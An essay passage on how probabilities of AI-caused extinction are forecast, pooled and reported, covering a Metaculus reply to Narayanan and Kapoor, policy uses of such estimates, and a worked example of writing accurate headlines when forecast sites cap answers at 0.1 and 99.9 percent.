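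*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a longer reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends the numbers themselves. People who refuse to give a probability still make claims about the future, such as that a risk is "negligible", and readers interpret such words differently. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock made the same complaint at a conference in June, saying that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. On 28 January 2022, Joe Biden used that phrase about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, when the Metaculus forecast stood at 45 percent. Two weeks later the forecast had reached 70 percent, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence for putting numbers on geopolitical events, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute, but little evidence for putting them on extinction.

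The Metaculus reply also gives an example of how two people might react to news. One puts AI doom at one in a million and the other at 10 percent. Then AI enables a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1 percent chance, and now raises their P(doom) to one in a thousand. The second had given it 80 percent, and moves only to 10.2 percent. The reply calls the first change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold, and the numbers don't fit together. If an attack has a 1 percent chance, and doom has a 0.1 percent chance after one, then P(doom) must be at least

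0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000,

which is ten times what the first person claimed to believe. The slip actually helps the case for numbers, since nobody could have caught it if the first person had gone from "negligible" to "very unlikely". But on Metaculus itself, both of that person's estimates would appear as 0.1 percent. Tracking how forecasts change is one of the main benefits that the reply claims for forecasting, and the floor would conceal the largest change in its own example.

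Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that a government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, which better forecasts of the overall risk wouldn't provide. A single P(doom) already includes guesses about what governments and companies will do. People who are confident that others will prevent a disaster will give a low estimate, and it would be a mistake to cancel the prevention because of that estimate. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke on the same panel as Tetlock, judges disaster planning by the harm it avoids, such as the difference between 100,000 deaths and 4,000. Forecasters could help more by giving two probabilities, one with a particular measure in place and one without.

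Some researchers want to replace the single number with a more detailed analysis. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise current methods for undocumented assumptions and for rarely examining seriously the routes by which AI could harm society. They propose adapting an established approach to risk assessment that tries to cover those routes systematically. This would give critics more to dispute than a bare percentage, but each step would still need a probability, and there may be no good data for the steps that matter most. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology, which is not what people are worried about.

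Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that nobody should base a costly policy on the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent, but that isn't a reason for governments to ignore the estimates altogether. A measure that is worth its cost even at one in a million doesn't need a precise P(doom), while one that is worth it only above 10 percent needs a much better argument than a survey. A government has to use some numbers to tell which kind of measure it is considering, and it can do that honestly only if the people who report the numbers also report the limits of those numbers.

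### Rewriting a headline

Suppose 100 people answer a question on a site that accepts 0.1 to 99.9 percent. They forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Entry | Number of forecasters | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the floor) | 55 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 20 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 15 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 8 | −1.39 |
| 99.9% (the ceiling) | 2 | +6.91 |

A journalist looks up the median and writes:

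> Experts put risk of AI extinction at 0.1%

Every reader will take this as an estimate of one in a thousand. But more than half of the entries are at the floor, so the forecasters' middle belief could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. An accurate headline is hardly longer:

> Most forecasters put risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.1% or less

The first paragraph of the article can supply the rest:

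The site accepts only forecasts from 0.1 to 99.9 percent. Of the 100 forecasts, 55 were at the minimum and two were at the maximum, so the median was 0.1 percent or less. The mean was 4.6 percent.

The journalist should always name the pooling method, because the mean of the same forecasts would have given a headline figure 46 times as high. The mean is fairly safe to print, since the cap barely affects it. An article that used the geometric mean of odds would have to give both 0.59 percent, the result if the entries are taken literally, and 0.013 percent, the result if the 55 people at the floor believe one in a million.

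The share of answers at each limit shows how many might have been more extreme without the cap. With 55 percent of forecasters at the floor, the site has not measured what most of its forecasters think, and a follow-up question with a lower floor would be more useful than another hundred forecasts on the same scale. An article about a survey should also say whether people had to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", because members of the public gave very different estimates in the two formats.

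Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest stating the chances of both dying and surviving, because people react differently to the two. This is especially useful at the ceiling, where "99.9 percent or more" sounds like a single opinion. Restating it as "a survival chance of one in a thousand or less" makes it easier to see that the two people who gave that answer might disagree a great deal.

Any chart should use a log-odds axis labelled in percentages, because a linear axis would crowd 90 of the 100 forecasts into the first twentieth of its width. Forecasts at the two limits need a different mark, such as an arrow pointing outwards, because a plain dot at 0.1 percent would repeat the mistake in the first headline.
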